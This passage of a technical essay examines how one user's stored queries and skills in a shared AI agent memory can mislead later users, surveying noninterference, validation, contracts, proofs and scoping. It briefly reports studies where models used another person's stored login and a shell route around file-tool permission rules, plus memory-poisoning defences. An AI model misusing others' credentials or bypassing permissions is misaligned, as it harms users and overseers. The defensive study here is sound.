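The store could also refuse any artifact with an unstated assumption. The procedure query would then need a parameter, say `count_by`, with no default value, so that every caller had to choose between counting patients and counting uses. Two of the Opus 5 runs made this kind of repair by turning the direction into an argument that each level had to supply. When the direction reversed again at level 6, they settled it within a few actions. The third run only edited the stored value and failed again. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) similarly recommends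 that skill authors state the conditions a skill supports and the cases in which it does not apply.

This is the most promising of the four replies, but it depends on the author noticing their own assumptions. Anyone who didn't think of units would approve the EHRAgent program that added up drug doses without checking their units. Wu and colleagues also found a run in which a smaller model made a script less general when rewriting it for the next level, replacing an adjustable step size with fixed numbers. Even with a perfect list of parameters, someone has to fill in `count_by` for the colleague, which again requires knowing what the colleague means.

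### Noninterference

A stricter platform could avoid judging fit by ensuring that the first analyst's work never affects the colleague. Computer security has a classical requirement of this kind. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, call one group of users noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

They model a system as a machine that starts in a fixed state and changes state each time a user issues a command. Let $w$ be a sequence of such commands, each paired with the user who issued it, and let $v_u(w)$ be what user $u$ sees after the whole sequence. Let $p_G(w)$ be the same sequence with every command from group $G$ deleted, an operation known as purging. Then $G$ does not interfere with group $G'$ if

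$$v_u(w) = v_u(p_G(w)) \quad \text{for every sequence } w \text{ and every } u \in G'.$$

In the hospital example, $w$ is the first analyst's request followed by the colleague's. Purging the first analyst's request leaves only the colleague's. With the invented table of procedures, the colleague sees B, C, D after the full sequence and A, B, C after the purged one, so the first analyst has interfered.

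The definition compares two histories, so a list of forbidden outputs can't replace it. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* makes the general point that outlawing certain behaviors does not capture security properties. B, C, D is a good output, and the first analyst was right to want it. The problem is visible only when that output is compared with the ranking the colleague would otherwise have received.

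One of Goguen and Meseguer's main examples is secrecy, where users with access to secrets must not affect what users below them see. Banning all such influence makes sense there, because any of it could leak something. But a shared store exists to let one person's work influence another's results. If no user may interfere with any other, which Goguen and Meseguer call complete isolation, the colleague's agent can't even learn from the first analyst's record which table holds the procedures, and each user would get the same answers from a private store as from the shared one.

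The benefit lost would be modest. In the web-navigation tests by Hu and colleagues, adding other users' experience to a user's own raised the share of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 points, depending on the model. The gain shrank as users had more experience of their own, from 4.10 points when they had none with a website to 1.30 when they had it for about half the tasks and −0.13 when they had it for nearly all.

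Goguen and Meseguer also allow conditional versions in which, for example, a command may affect other users only if the user issuing it has permission to do so. That would not protect the colleague either, because the first analyst had every permission needed.

Aircraft designers faced a similar difficulty with flight programs that share one computer. The programs must not corrupt each other's work, but they have to exchange data, so strict noninterference is too strong a requirement. Writing exceptions into the rule risks exempting too much. *A Model of Cooperative Noninterference for Integrated Modular Avionics* (Di Vito, 1999) instead compares the shared computer with a reference system in which each program has its own computer. The shared computer must produce no behavior that the reference system could not, apart from minor differences in timing.

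### Comparing with a clean store

Yang and colleagues use a comparison of this kind for agent memory. Their reference is the store as it was before the source user's interaction. Writing that interaction produces a second store, $S^+ = W(S, u_s, x_s, y_s, a_s)$, and the agent then handles the later request once with each:

$$(y^-, a^-) = f(u_\ell, x_\ell, R(S, u_\ell, x_\ell)), \qquad (y^+, a^+) = f(u_\ell, x_\ell, R(S^+, u_\ell, x_\ell))$$

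Noninterference would require the two results to be equal. Yang and colleagues object only to a change that comes from the added record and harms the later task, and they say outright that they do not aim to end all transfer between users. If $q$ scores a result against what the later user meant, a defense meets this weaker target when

$$q(y^+, a^+) \ge q(y^-, a^-).$$

A record that shows the agent the right table may change the answer as much as it likes, provided the answer gets no worse.

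This target applies to the agent and the store together, not just to the artifact as fit does, so a query that doesn't fit causes no harm if the agent ignores or corrects it. Meeting the target also doesn't guarantee a right answer. If the agent would have counted patients even with a clean store, the colleague gets the wrong ranking either way and the comparison detects no contamination.

A fair test of a defense also has to count the benefits of memory. Yang and colleagues could not measure them because their agent already got every later task right without the record. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemDev-Bench*, measured both benefits and harms for a coding agent with memories of earlier tasks in the same software project. On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, it solved 35.3% without memory. With the best memory system and the longest histories, memory turned failure into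 success in 12.1% of comparisons and success into failure in 4.8%, which raised the solve rate to 42.6%.

On 50 tasks that the agent usually solved, however, five memory systems broke more tasks than they rescued when the history included unrelated tasks. On average they broke 3.7% and rescued 3.2%, which lowered the success rate from 94.0% to 93.5%. That difference is too small to mean much on 50 tasks, but it makes sense that memory would do more harm than good when the agent already solves most tasks without it. The histories came from earlier work on one project, with no attempt to follow separate users' conventions, so the rates in a hospital could be quite different.

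### Seeing the harm in live use

Attributing a failure to memory takes care, even when an experimenter can build both stores, reset them between runs, and look up the right answer, because an agent may fail a task on one run and solve it on the next. Chen and colleagues therefore took 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory, and manually reviewed the failed runs with memory. They attributed a failure to memory only when memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision, and found 115 such cases. Memories whose assumptions didn't fit the new task caused failures most often when the history contained only related tasks, so retrieving more relevant records would not have prevented these failures.

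The hospital's platform normally produces only one of the two rankings, but it could rerun the colleague's request without the first analyst's record and notice that the rankings differ. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) uses such paired runs, with and without a skill, to learn when loading the skill is worthwhile. But that method learns from tasks with checkable results. Without an answer key, the hospital would know that the record had changed the ranking, but not whether the change did harm. It could at least ask the colleague whether the ranking should count patients or uses.

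Running every request twice doubles the computation, and an agent that retrieves four records needs four extra runs to test each one separately, plus any repeats to allow for chance. After a few months, there may also be no clean store to compare with. If the agent has already used the first analyst's query to answer someone else and saved that answer too, the copy produces the same wrong ranking even after the original record is removed, so the comparison doesn't detect the harm.

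User complaints won't reveal the wrong ranking when it looks plausible, and spot checks of accuracy will pass an agent that guessed correctly. Li and colleagues count a correct answer as grounded only if the agent also asked about every ambiguity that mattered. An agent that silently assumes the colleague means "uses" will get that answer right, but it will get the next analyst's wrong if that person means patients. Although a platform can't observe what the colleague meant, it can record whether the agent asked.

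## Validation: tests, contracts and proofs

A platform can check an artifact when saving it and again before reusing it for another user's request. Each check compares the artifact with a specification, which is a statement of what the artifact should or should not do. Someone has to supply the specification, and a pass means only that the artifact agrees with it.

### Scanning and test runs

The weakest check scans for known signs of trouble, such as a leaked password or a command that deletes files. Its specification is a list of forbidden patterns, usually from a security team or an outside vendor. The hospital's stored query passes because it only reads one table. The hospital could flag every `COUNT(DISTINCT ...)`, but that would also flag the query for every analyst who does want patients counted.

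A test run executes the artifact on an example. The weakest test requires only that the program finishes. EHRAgent used this test and so saved wrong programs along with right ones. A better test compares the output with an expected result. Li's survey of 124 papers on skill libraries, *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), lists how representative systems decide what to admit. Of the seven that store executable code, two require a unit test, which checks one piece of code against an expected result. Four rely on trial runs or on a reward from the task environment, and one has another agent inspect the code. Some libraries of written instructions have a language model grade each entry against a rubric.

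These checks support different conclusions. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Harnessing Agent Skills* that the test has to match the claim. An agent may load a skill without following it, and the skill's code may run without the task succeeding. A unit test gives better evidence, but it depends on where its expected result comes from. If the agent writes the test from the first analyst's request, the expected result will be a count of patients, and the stored query will pass.

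### ContractSkill, step by step

A contract attaches conditions to an artifact. A precondition must hold before a step runs, and a postcondition must hold afterwards. *ContractSkill* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that operate websites. It starts from an earlier benchmark in which curated skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 points, while skills that models wrote for themselves brought no benefit on average. Lu and colleagues attribute this lack of benefit to the skills' format. Loose text doesn't specify what must be true before a step or how to tell that it worked, so when a skill fails, the agent rewrites all of it or abandons it.

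The process begins with a model that drafts a skill from the task and the first web page. The draft then becomes a structured object

$$s = (g, P, U, Q, R, T)$$

with a goal $g$, preconditions $P$, an ordered list of steps $U$, postconditions $Q$, recovery rules $R$ and termination checks $T$. Each step names a page element, an action such as a click, any arguments, and the evidence that should appear on the page afterwards. Templates supply much of that evidence. After the agent types into a box, for example, the box must contain the typed value.

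A verifier then runs the skill and inspects the page with fixed rules about its address, text and form values. No language model judges the result. If the task succeeds, the verifier returns 1. Otherwise it returns the number of the failed step, an error code and the relevant part of the log. There are five error codes:

- the page element is missing
- the page is in the wrong state
- the action completed without the expected effect
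- the agent is looping or has run out of steps
- the page does not accept the input

A repair module uses the code to choose a small patch, such as a new way to find the element, an extra precondition or a corrected argument. The system scores each patched skill with

$$J(s) = \mathrm{Succ}(s) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Cost}(s) - \gamma\,\mathrm{Edit}(s, s_0),$$

where $\mathrm{Succ}$ is task success, $\mathrm{Cost}$ covers actions and tool calls, $\mathrm{Edit}$ measures the distance from the original draft $s_0$, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the weights. It accepts a patch only if the score goes up.

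Lu and colleagues tested the method on VisualWebArena, which has long tasks on realistic websites, and MiniWoB, which has short, controlled ones.

| Benchmark | Model | No skill | Self-written skill | ContractSkill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | GLM-4.6V | 12.5% | 9.4% | 28.1% |
| | Qwen3.5-Plus | 28.1% | 10.9% | 37.5% |
| MiniWoB | GLM-4.6V | 61.5% | 66.5% | 77.5% |
| | Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.5% | 60.5% | 81.0% |

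The verifier that guides the repairs also scores the results, which gives ContractSkill an advantage over unrepaired skills. In a fairer comparison on MiniWoB, GLM and Qwen rewrote their skills in free text after seeing them fail. They reached only 62.0% and 60.5%, so the structure and the targeted patches seem to matter. The VisualWebArena figures are less certain because Lu and colleagues describe 100 tasks and three runs, but no whole number of successes in 300 attempts gives 28.1%. All six percentages would fit 64 tasks, in which case Qwen's gain over using no skill is six tasks.

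A contract for the hospital's query might require that the procedures table exist before the query runs and that the query return three rows in descending order of count. If the postcondition doesn't specify what to count, both ways of counting satisfy it. If the model writes the postcondition from the first analyst's request, it will specify patients, and the stored query will satisfy that too. A wrong ranking also leaves no visible trace, unlike a web form that fails to submit.

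### Testing the contract itself

A contract can be wrong even when the skill is fine. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-V*, use the outcomes of tasks to find such errors. Each of their skills has a stated intent, a procedure, version numbers and a rubric. The rubric contains conditions for when the skill applies and a list of weighted criteria for what the agent should visibly do. For a single skill, the score of an attempt is

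$$q = \frac{\sum_j w_j m_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 if the attempt met it and 0 if not. An attempt passes if $q$ is at least 0.7 and it broke no mandatory criterion.

The system compares this verdict with the environment's report of success or failure. The contract may be too loose if an attempt passed the rubric but failed the task, and too strict if it failed the rubric but completed the task. A language model proposes a revision, and the system applies the new rubric to stored attempts. It discards any revision that disagrees with the outcomes more often, rejects more successful attempts, or lowers balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures).

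On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the full system succeeded 95.3% of the time, compared with 75.0% without the replay check. The version without the check committed 46 revisions, nine of which made at least one of the three measures worse, while the full system committed ten.

Ma and colleagues also check whether a retrieved skill applies to the task. When the agent chose skills by similarity alone, it succeeded in 71.9% of tasks. Enforcing the conditions in the contracts raised this to 89.1%, and adding a language model to judge applicability raised it to 95.3%. The judge confidently rejected 29.6% of the skills retrieved during training, which suggests that a skill on the same subject as the task often doesn't apply to it.

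Neither mechanism carries over easily to the hospital. The household simulator reports whether each task succeeded, but no such report exists for a ranking of procedures. The judge can tell from a household task whether the agent should heat or clean an object, but can't tell from the colleague's question which count is wanted. A careful judge would therefore answer "uncertain", and Skill-V keeps skills judged uncertain.

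### Acceptance checks in SKILL.nb

*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) stores each web procedure as a notebook, a file that mixes prose with runnable code and keeps the output of each piece of code beside it. Every step has a short intent, a procedure in prose, optional code, and two gates, which are small programs that check the browser's state, one before the step and one after.

One of their examples creates a merge request on GitLab, which asks a software project to accept changes from one branch of its code into another. The first step must open the right form. One gate checks that the agent is logged in and has all the inputs. A second checks that the browser has reached the new merge request page and that the page has controls for both branches. If the code fails either gate, the agent tries the prose procedure. If that fails, it works from the intent alone. If that also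 fails, the run ends unresolved and goes to maintenance.

A repair made during a run is temporary. To enter the shared library, it must pass the gates on the run that exposed the problem and then an offline review, which can include logged runs and regression checks (tests that earlier successes still work). The system creates a new version of the notebook only after the repair passes both.

The system also needs a rule for how much evidence justifies turning a prose step into code. It replays past decisions and estimates how often a given threshold would have let through a harmful change. It uses the upper end of the estimate's confidence interval, so that a short clean record doesn't count as proof of safety. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 35% after five cases with no harmful changes, and about 5% after 50 such cases.

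On 258 difficult web tasks, removing the gates lowered success from 38.4% to 32.6% and raised the share of updates that broke something from 3.3% to 18.6%. The gates also helped when a website changed. The agent completed 111 of 180 tasks on GitLab 18 with notebooks learned on GitLab 15, and 110 when it started fresh. ReasoningBank, another system, which stores its lessons as text, fell from 90 to 70.

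The values that the gates check come from the current task. A later user who wants a merge request names the project, the branches and the reviewer, which is a good part of the specification. The colleague who asks about procedures specifies only that there should be three, so a gate can confirm only that three came back, and the stored query passes. Even if the query failed, the agent would fall back on the prose, which might still contain the line "count each patient once".

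### Proof-carrying skills

A proof can cover every case, including those that no test has tried. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (May 2026), Metere proposed that a skill should come with evidence that the platform can recheck. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, in which the supplier of a program ships a proof with it and the recipient's computer verifies the proof. Metere's platform reruns the analysis on the files it is about to load, so its approval applies only to that version of the files.

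The proposal analyzes a skill's scripts separately from the language model that reads the skill. The scripts are ordinary programs, so an analyzer can work out from their code what they might do. The model is unpredictable, so Metere assumes it may request anything and verifies only what the platform allows.

Each skill has a manifest that declares a set of capabilities $D$, such as reading files or contacting web addresses. A session leaves a trace $\tau$, which lists in order every tool call that the model requested and every effect that the scripts produced. If $\Pi_C(\tau)$ is the set of capabilities that appear in the trace, containment means

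$$\Pi_C(\tau) \subseteq D \quad \text{for every session.}$$

Metere uses three methods to establish this:

- Method A analyzes each script and computes a set that includes every effect the script could have. The skill passes if this set lies within the declared capabilities.
- Method B sends all the model's tool calls through one function that accepts only calls with a declared capability. Its specification is a refinement type, an ordinary data type with a condition attached, such as "an integer between 0 and 255".
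- Method C searches all sequences of calls up to a fixed length for one in which something changed without an approved entry in the audit log. The platform itself compares its log with what happened, typically after about 100 calls, so longer sessions rely on that check.

The first two methods each cover what the other misses. For example, the model may make a permitted call that starts a script, which may then contact a website. Method B covers only the call, and Method A only the script.

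In Metere's worked example, a skill downloads web pages and summarizes them. Its manifest declared two capabilities, but Method A found that the script also wrote files to a cache. The operator added the missing permission to the manifest, and the skill passed. This was a sensible repair, and the analysis found a behavior that a reader of the manifest would have missed. However, the specification came with the skill, and the operator changed it to match the code.

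The definition is slightly stronger than what the methods guarantee. Metere counts denied requests as part of the trace, and nothing stops the model from requesting an undeclared capability. Method B prevents such a request from running, but the request still appears in the trace. The argument supports the narrower claim that every effect that takes place is declared, which is the containment property a hospital would care about.

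It also rests on the strong assumption that the runtime, the software that runs the agent, is correct, intercepts every tool call, leaves no way around the checking function and keeps a faithful log. Existing systems don't always meet these conditions. Xia and colleagues applied their skill-management design to Deep Agents and Hermes Agent and found a route through the command shell that the rules for file tools did not cover.

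Metere's evidence is a suite of 53 passing tests and a sample skill. The analysis has not been tried on a large collection of skills, so its false alarm rate is unknown. The published code is also simpler than the theory. The worked example uses the analysis tool Semgrep and the logic solver Z3, whereas the default software searches scripts for text patterns and tries sequences of calls one by one. A pattern search can miss a call made under an unusual name, so the proof for Method A does not automatically apply to the default software. Metere estimates that trying every sequence is practical for up to ten capabilities and eight calls. With three capabilities and 100 calls, there are $4^{100}$ sequences, or about $10^{60}$.

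### Rice's theorem and cautious analysis

Method A has to predict a program's effects without running it, and Rice's theorem (1953) limits what it can predict. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless every computable function has that property or none does.

A similar limit applies to effects, such as whether a program contacts a website. For any program $q$ that never uses the network, we can build a program $p$ that runs $q$ and then contacts a website. Because $p$ contacts the website exactly when $q$ finishes, an algorithm that could always tell whether a program contacts a website could also always tell whether a program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

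Static analysis gets around the limit by giving up exact answers. Let $E(p)$ be the true set of effects of $p$. The analyzer computes a larger set $\widehat{E}(p)$ that is certain to contain it. If

$$E(p) \subseteq \widehat{E}(p) \subseteq D,$$

the program is safe to run under its manifest. If $\widehat{E}(p)$ is not inside $D$, the program may still be harmless, and the analyzer simply can't tell. For the program above, it would report network access even if $q$ ran forever.

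To compute the larger set, the analyzer works with summaries instead of actual values, such as a range for a number or a pattern for a file name. At a branch, it combines the effects of both sides. It repeats its analysis of a loop until the summary stops changing, and widens the summary if that takes too long. If a script builds new code and runs it, Metere has the analyzer assume that the new code could do anything. The website example shows that the exact set of effects can't be computed in general, although Metere writes that it can be for mainstream scripting languages. The method needs only the larger set.

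This approach suits questions about limits, where overestimating is safe, but in a ranking neither overestimating nor underestimating is safe. The containment proof also gives the same result for both ways of counting, since both queries only read the procedures table. One could instead try to prove that the stored query always gives the same result as a reference query. That proof would fail if the reference used `COUNT(*)` and succeed if it counted patients, so whoever chose the reference would have decided what the colleague meant.

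### The procedure query under each check

The table lists the outcome for the colleague. It uses the invented figures, in which the ranking is B, C, D by patients and A, B, C by uses.

| Check | Specification | Who supplies it | Stored query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | Forbidden patterns | Security team or vendor | Passes |
| Run to completion | The program finishes | Platform | Passes |
| Test from the first request | B, C, D | First analyst, or the agent that served them | Passes |
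| Contract | Conditions before and after each step | The model that wrote the skill, with templates | Passes |
| Proof of containment | Declared capabilities | Skill author or operator | Passes |
| Test from the later request | A, B, C | Colleague | Fails |

Only the last check catches the error, and the colleague can't supply it because A, B, C is the answer the agent was asked to find. Yang and colleagues suggest that platforms revalidate an artifact before another user benefits from it, but they don't say what to compare it with and didn't test the idea.

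### Checking without an answer key

Three partial solutions are available, and they work best together. None of them appears to have been tested against contamination.

The first test is to run the query on a small invented database. Suppose one patient has procedure A three times, and two other patients have procedure B once each. The stored query ranks B first, while a query that counts uses ranks A first. The tester can work out both results by hand, so they no longer need to know the real ranking. They must still know which result is right and think to include a patient with repeated procedures, because the two queries agree without one.

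A second solution can help find such a case. The agent writes a new query from the colleague's request without seeing the stored one, and a program tries small databases, looking for one on which the two give different results. This requires no expected answer. A single difference shows that the queries are not equivalent, but finding none doesn't prove that they are, because no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of SQL queries.

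The tests by Yang and colleagues would make this method look better than it is, because the agent could complete all the later tasks without the source record. A fresh query would nearly always have been right, so a comparison would have exposed almost every wrong answer. On an ordinary mix of MIMIC-III questions, however, EHRAgent without memory answered only about half correctly, so many disagreements would come from a faulty new query rather than from anyone's convention. A current model should do better, but a fresh query is also most likely to be wrong on complicated databases, where agents seem to rely most on stored code.

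Agreement is not conclusive either, because the same model may make the same wrong assumption twice, especially about a phrase like "last year". Writing a fresh solution also gives up much of the time that the store was meant to save. A platform could limit this loss by comparing solutions only when an artifact first passes from one user to another, although the next colleague to ask may mean something different.

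When the two queries disagree, the platform can ask the user to decide. It can base the question on the invented database, without showing any code, by asking, "If one patient has procedure A three times and two patients have procedure B once each, which is more frequent?" The reply supplies the missing part of the specification. Li, Gong and colleagues found that agents are poor at choosing such questions unaided, but a disagreement between two queries would at least point to a choice that changes the result.

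Researchers could test Yang and colleagues' conventions again with this comparison added, and include later tasks that the agent sometimes fails. They would need to count the remaining wrong answers, the unnecessary questions, and the cases where both queries produced the same mistake.

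## Scope: who may use an artifact, and when it applies

A platform can also prevent the wrong ranking by not reusing the first analyst's query for the colleague's request. It can do this using either the query's visibility scope (who may retrieve it) or its applicability scope (when it gives the right result).

The colleague is allowed to see the query, but it doesn't apply. The reverse can also happen. Suppose a second hospital uses the same agent service and table layout, and an analyst there is preparing a utilization review that should count each patient once. The query would do exactly what the analyst needs, but the hospitals are not allowed to see each other's work. These problems need separate fixes, because stricter permissions between hospitals would not help the colleague, and a better description of the query would not give the second hospital permission to use it.

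### Checking permission on every route

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, state the visibility rule as a condition on retrieval. Let $r(a)$ be the records that the store returns to agent $a$, let $s_w$ be the scope attached to record $w$, and let $G$ be the platform's policy. Then

$$w \in r(a) \implies \mathrm{auth}(a, s_w, G),$$

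where $\mathrm{auth}$ is true if the policy entitles the agent to see records with that scope. The scopes are nested. A record may be visible to a single agent, to a fleet (a group of agents), or to a whole tenant (a customer whose data the service keeps apart from other customers' data). The rule has to hold on every route by which a record can reach an agent.

On May 30, 2026, they tested it on MemClaw, a memory service in commercial use. Three of the five authors work for the company Caura.ai, and the group built both the service and the test. They set up one tenant with four fleets of six agents. One agent in each fleet saved two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself alone, and all 24 agents then looked for all eight secrets. The policy allowed 28 of these 192 attempts and forbade 164.

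Searches returned the secret in 72 of the 164 forbidden cases (44%) and missed it in 4 of the 28 allowed ones. They used a key that covers the whole tenant and added the agent's fleet as a filter. The 44% is therefore evidence that the filter was unreliable, not that anyone exceeded the key's permissions.

An agent can also fetch a record directly if it knows the record's identifier. When the researchers tested this with keys tied to individual agents, an agent without the right to read other fleets' records fetched one anyway. The service had identified the agent correctly, but the code for direct fetches checked only the tenant. The operator fixed this the next day. When the researchers tried again, agents without the right got none of 36 records from other fleets, and agents with the right got all 36.

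The new trial tested only fetching by identifier. In a separate experiment, agents from other fleets found nothing in 80 searches, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier 44%. Margalit and colleagues report that isolation between tenants held, but they ran every test inside a single tenant and leave cross-tenant tests to future work. A hospital would want to see those tests before sharing the service with a competitor.

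Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends dividing memory by session, user, tenant, agent or group, depending on the workload, and treating access across those boundaries as an exception that someone must grant. In Amazon's memory service, a path such as `/support-agent/{actorId}/preferences` gives each user a separate partition. A separate access policy limits which paths the agent can reach, so if the agent constructs a wrong path, its request is denied.

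AWS warns against sharing memory by default but accepts shared partitions that somebody has designed and authorized, such as product information for every support agent. The guidance is about poisoning, but partitions also prevent accidental contamination between the people they separate. Partitioning does not protect two analysts from each other if their employer has deliberately put them in the same partition.

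### Naming the owner of a record

A platform can also leave a record visible and tell the model whose it is. So and colleagues tried this in their stress test, where the only login in memory for one app belonged to someone else. They compared notes that began "Earlier session" with otherwise identical notes that began "Earlier session for" and the owner's name. Across seven models, adding the name cut misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1.

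The models were not simply matching names with usernames. When the usernames were phone numbers, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 each used the other person's login in 17 of 35 runs without the owner's name and in none with it. The form of the label mattered a great deal, however:

| How the note presents the login | DeepSeek, misuse in 35 runs | Sonnet 5, misuse in 35 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Record with no owner | 31 | 31 |
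| Same record, plus a general rule to use only the user's own logins | 13 | 25 |
| Owner in brackets at the end of the line | 23 | 28 |
| Owner as a possessive before the app's name | 8 | 0 |
| Owner in a field at the start of the line | 4 | 3 |
| "Earlier session for" and the owner's name | 0 | 1 |
| Field at the start, wrongly naming the current user | 32 | 30 |

The "Earlier session" notes also left out a line telling the agent that it could log in directly. This omission probably explains part of their success, since even without a name they led to only 9 and 20 misuses. However, when memory held only the user's own logins, each model completed three to five fewer tasks with the named notes than with plain records. The last row shows that a wrong label is about as bad as none, which is why So and colleagues recommend taking the owner from the authenticated session.

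An owner's name works well as a label for a login because the login is right only for that person. But two analysts often want the same thing from a query, so labeling the hospital's record "written for the first analyst" would not help the colleague's agent decide whether to reuse it. "Counts each patient once" would be a more useful label.

### Attaching conditions to a procedure

DiscernMem, the system in *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Hao, Cai and colleagues, 2026), attaches labels of this kind to memories. It serves teams of agents with fixed roles, such as a critic that checks answers. Each memory contains a one-sentence rule, the role that owns it, a list of situations in which to use it, and a list of situations in which to avoid it. An agent that receives the rule also sees both lists. If a situation matches both, the avoid list takes precedence.

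A language model drafts the lists from the episode that produced the rule. The system then revises them using evidence from later tasks. After a task $q$, it runs the task again with only memory $m$ and once more with no memory, and compares the scores:

$$\Delta(q) = s(q; m) - s(q; \varnothing).$$

If a memory lowered the score on a task, a model checks whether the task met the conditions for using that memory. If it didn't, the system leaves the rule unchanged and may add a situation to the avoid list. If it did, the system looks for a fault in the rule and tests any repair on that task and some earlier ones. The system widens the use list only after the memory has helped on at least two tasks.

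One of the critic's rules was to keep only the directly credited director when a film lists several. This helped with questions about directors. But when the critic later received the rule for a question about the composer of the film *Step Across the Border*, it rejected the correct answer, Fred Frith, because he was not the director. The rule was sound, like `COUNT(DISTINCT subject_id)`, and the system kept it unchanged for questions about directors.

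DiscernMem had the best average score in each of three agent frameworks, by 0.70, 0.51 and 4.32 points. Hao and colleagues also report gains of 11 to 17 points over using no memory, but they took the no-memory scores from another paper. When they ran their own software without memories in one framework, it scored 26.43 on planning and 80.75 on coding. The full system scored 29.15 and 81.60, so the memories probably added about three points on planning and one on coding.

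One experiment measured how much the rules' conditions contribute by hiding them from the agents, searching by the rule's text alone and letting any role receive any rule. Scores fell by 1.75 points on planning and 1.15 on coding. Each figure comes from a single run, and the planning benchmark has only 60 problems, so the conditions may help a little or not at all.

The hospital could not adopt the system as it stands. DiscernMem refuses to store code or query templates, and it needs tasks that a program can rerun and score. It also never removes anything from an avoid list, so one overly broad entry can permanently block a good rule. The two lists are still easy to borrow:

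```
use when:   the request says to count each patient once
avoid when: the request asks for the number of uses
query:      the stored procedure query, unchanged
```

The colleague didn't specify how to count, so the question matches neither list. A platform that requires a match on the use list would withhold the query, while one that checks only the avoid list would supply it and produce the wrong ranking. Requiring a match is safer for code that contains a convention.

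The "use when" line is also nearly identical to the instruction that the text-level sanitizer deleted. That instruction expressed the first analyst's preference, which is the best available description of when the query applies. If a platform stored the preference as a condition, the colleague would not inherit it as an instruction, and the platform would still have a record of what the code does.

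The store then has to keep two nearly identical queries, one for each way of counting, which some stores would make difficult. MemClaw rejected 206 of 400 test writes, mostly as duplicates. In all 90 cases where it admitted two conflicting statements, it marked the older one as outdated. That is right for the facts in the test, such as the region where a service runs, because they can have only one current value. But both ways of counting procedures are current, so a store that treated queries the same way could lose one that somebody needs.

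### Keeping the scope when a record becomes a skill

Platforms often turn several records into a general skill, and the limits on the original records can disappear in the process. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AECG*, prevent this with a simple rule. If a system derives skill $k$ from memory $m$, then

$$s(k) = s(m),$$

where $s$ is the level of teamwork at which the memory proved useful. It may be the plan for the whole team, one stage of the work, or one agent's role in that stage. An agent may retrieve a skill only for decisions at the same level.

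In a test on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, agents without the rule used skills at the wrong level 36.5% of the time, and their success rate fell from 68.18% to 51.29%. With no memory, it was 55.68%. On a coding benchmark, removing the rule lowered success from 77.87% to 69.53%, slightly above the 68.85% without memory. All figures are averages of three runs. The ScienceWorld result shows that experience can do more harm than good outside the setting it came from, although the settings here were levels of teamwork, not different users. For the hospital, the equivalent rule would be that a skill built from one analyst's sessions stays with that analyst until someone decides to share it.

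Tian and colleagues also use failures to narrow when a skill applies. If the failures share a recognizable context, the system excludes that context and leaves the procedure unchanged. If they occur across contexts, it repairs the procedure. The changed skill must fix the recorded failures and do nearly as well as the old one on earlier successes. The system must define the excluded context using only what it can observe before the run, such as the task, the tool or the input. This information would not distinguish the colleague from another analyst who types the same question but does want patients counted.

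### When a mismatch does no harm

A procedure can be wrong for a task without misleading the agent. In *Procedural Memory Under Change*, Cao (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a procedure for buying almonds and rice crackers as cheaply as possible: search for each product, discard false matches, take the lowest price and add up the prices. The tasks then broke the procedure's assumptions by requiring several units, supplying a finished table instead of a website, or offering a discount on a particular pair.

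In one task, the cheapest almonds and the cheapest crackers cost \$4 each, or \$8 together. Another pair cost \$6 each, but a \$5 discount brought the total to \$7. The model chose the \$7 pair with each of three versions of the procedure and without any procedure. Across 32 runs, 24 of them with a procedure, none of the errors Cao had defined in advance appeared.

Every prompt in this experiment stated the prices, quantities and discounts in full, so the model never needed the procedure to fill a gap. The colleague's question doesn't say how to count, and the stored query fills that gap. This difference may be the main reason Cao found no errors and Yang and colleagues found so many, but the studies also differ in their models and tasks, and Cao's procedures were text. Complete information doesn't always protect an agent. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, the agents could read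 both the faulty program and the correct test that caught it, but most models still followed their old notes.

Cao ran each combination once. In an earlier pilot, with two versions of the procedure, the model bought almonds at \$7.40 when they were available for \$3.20, and spent \$36.80 in total. Without a procedure, it found the best total, \$20.00. Follow-up tests did not explain the difference.

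### Who writes the conditions

The first analyst mentioned a utilization review, which hints that the rule is local. Many users give no such hint, like the user in the chat workspace who just approved the agent's suggestion to skip messages with links. People write requests to get their own work done and have little reason to think about who might reuse the result.

A model can try to infer the scope, with mixed results. In a test by So and colleagues, a model was given a list of users and asked to work out who owned each login that had no named owner. It identified 69% of the owners, but none when the usernames were phone numbers. The scope of a query is probably harder to infer, because the code contains no username and the person who wrote the request may not have thought about other uses.

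*MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for software developers in which the model proposes a scope for each item (the current session, the current project or all of the developer's work) and saves nothing without the developer's approval. In a study where 132 participants each built two rental websites, the stored scope matched the one the participant wanted for 75.7% of items, compared with 57.8% for participants who kept their notes in ordinary text files. The improvement over a system that saved memories automatically was not statistically significant, and the automatic system did slightly better when participants moved to the second website (69.7% against 68.0%).

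Even with confirmation, about a quarter of the items had a scope their own author didn't want. The participants also judged only where a rule should apply in their own work, while the hospital's analyst would have to predict what colleagues need, which is harder. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 other developers beforehand, and 11 of them rarely looked at individual memory entries. One opened the agent's memory during the interview and found more than a thousand lines. So a hospital can't count on its analysts to review a long list of saved queries.

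The colleague can judge better than anyone whether the query fits, but only if someone tells them there is a choice.

### Choosing a default

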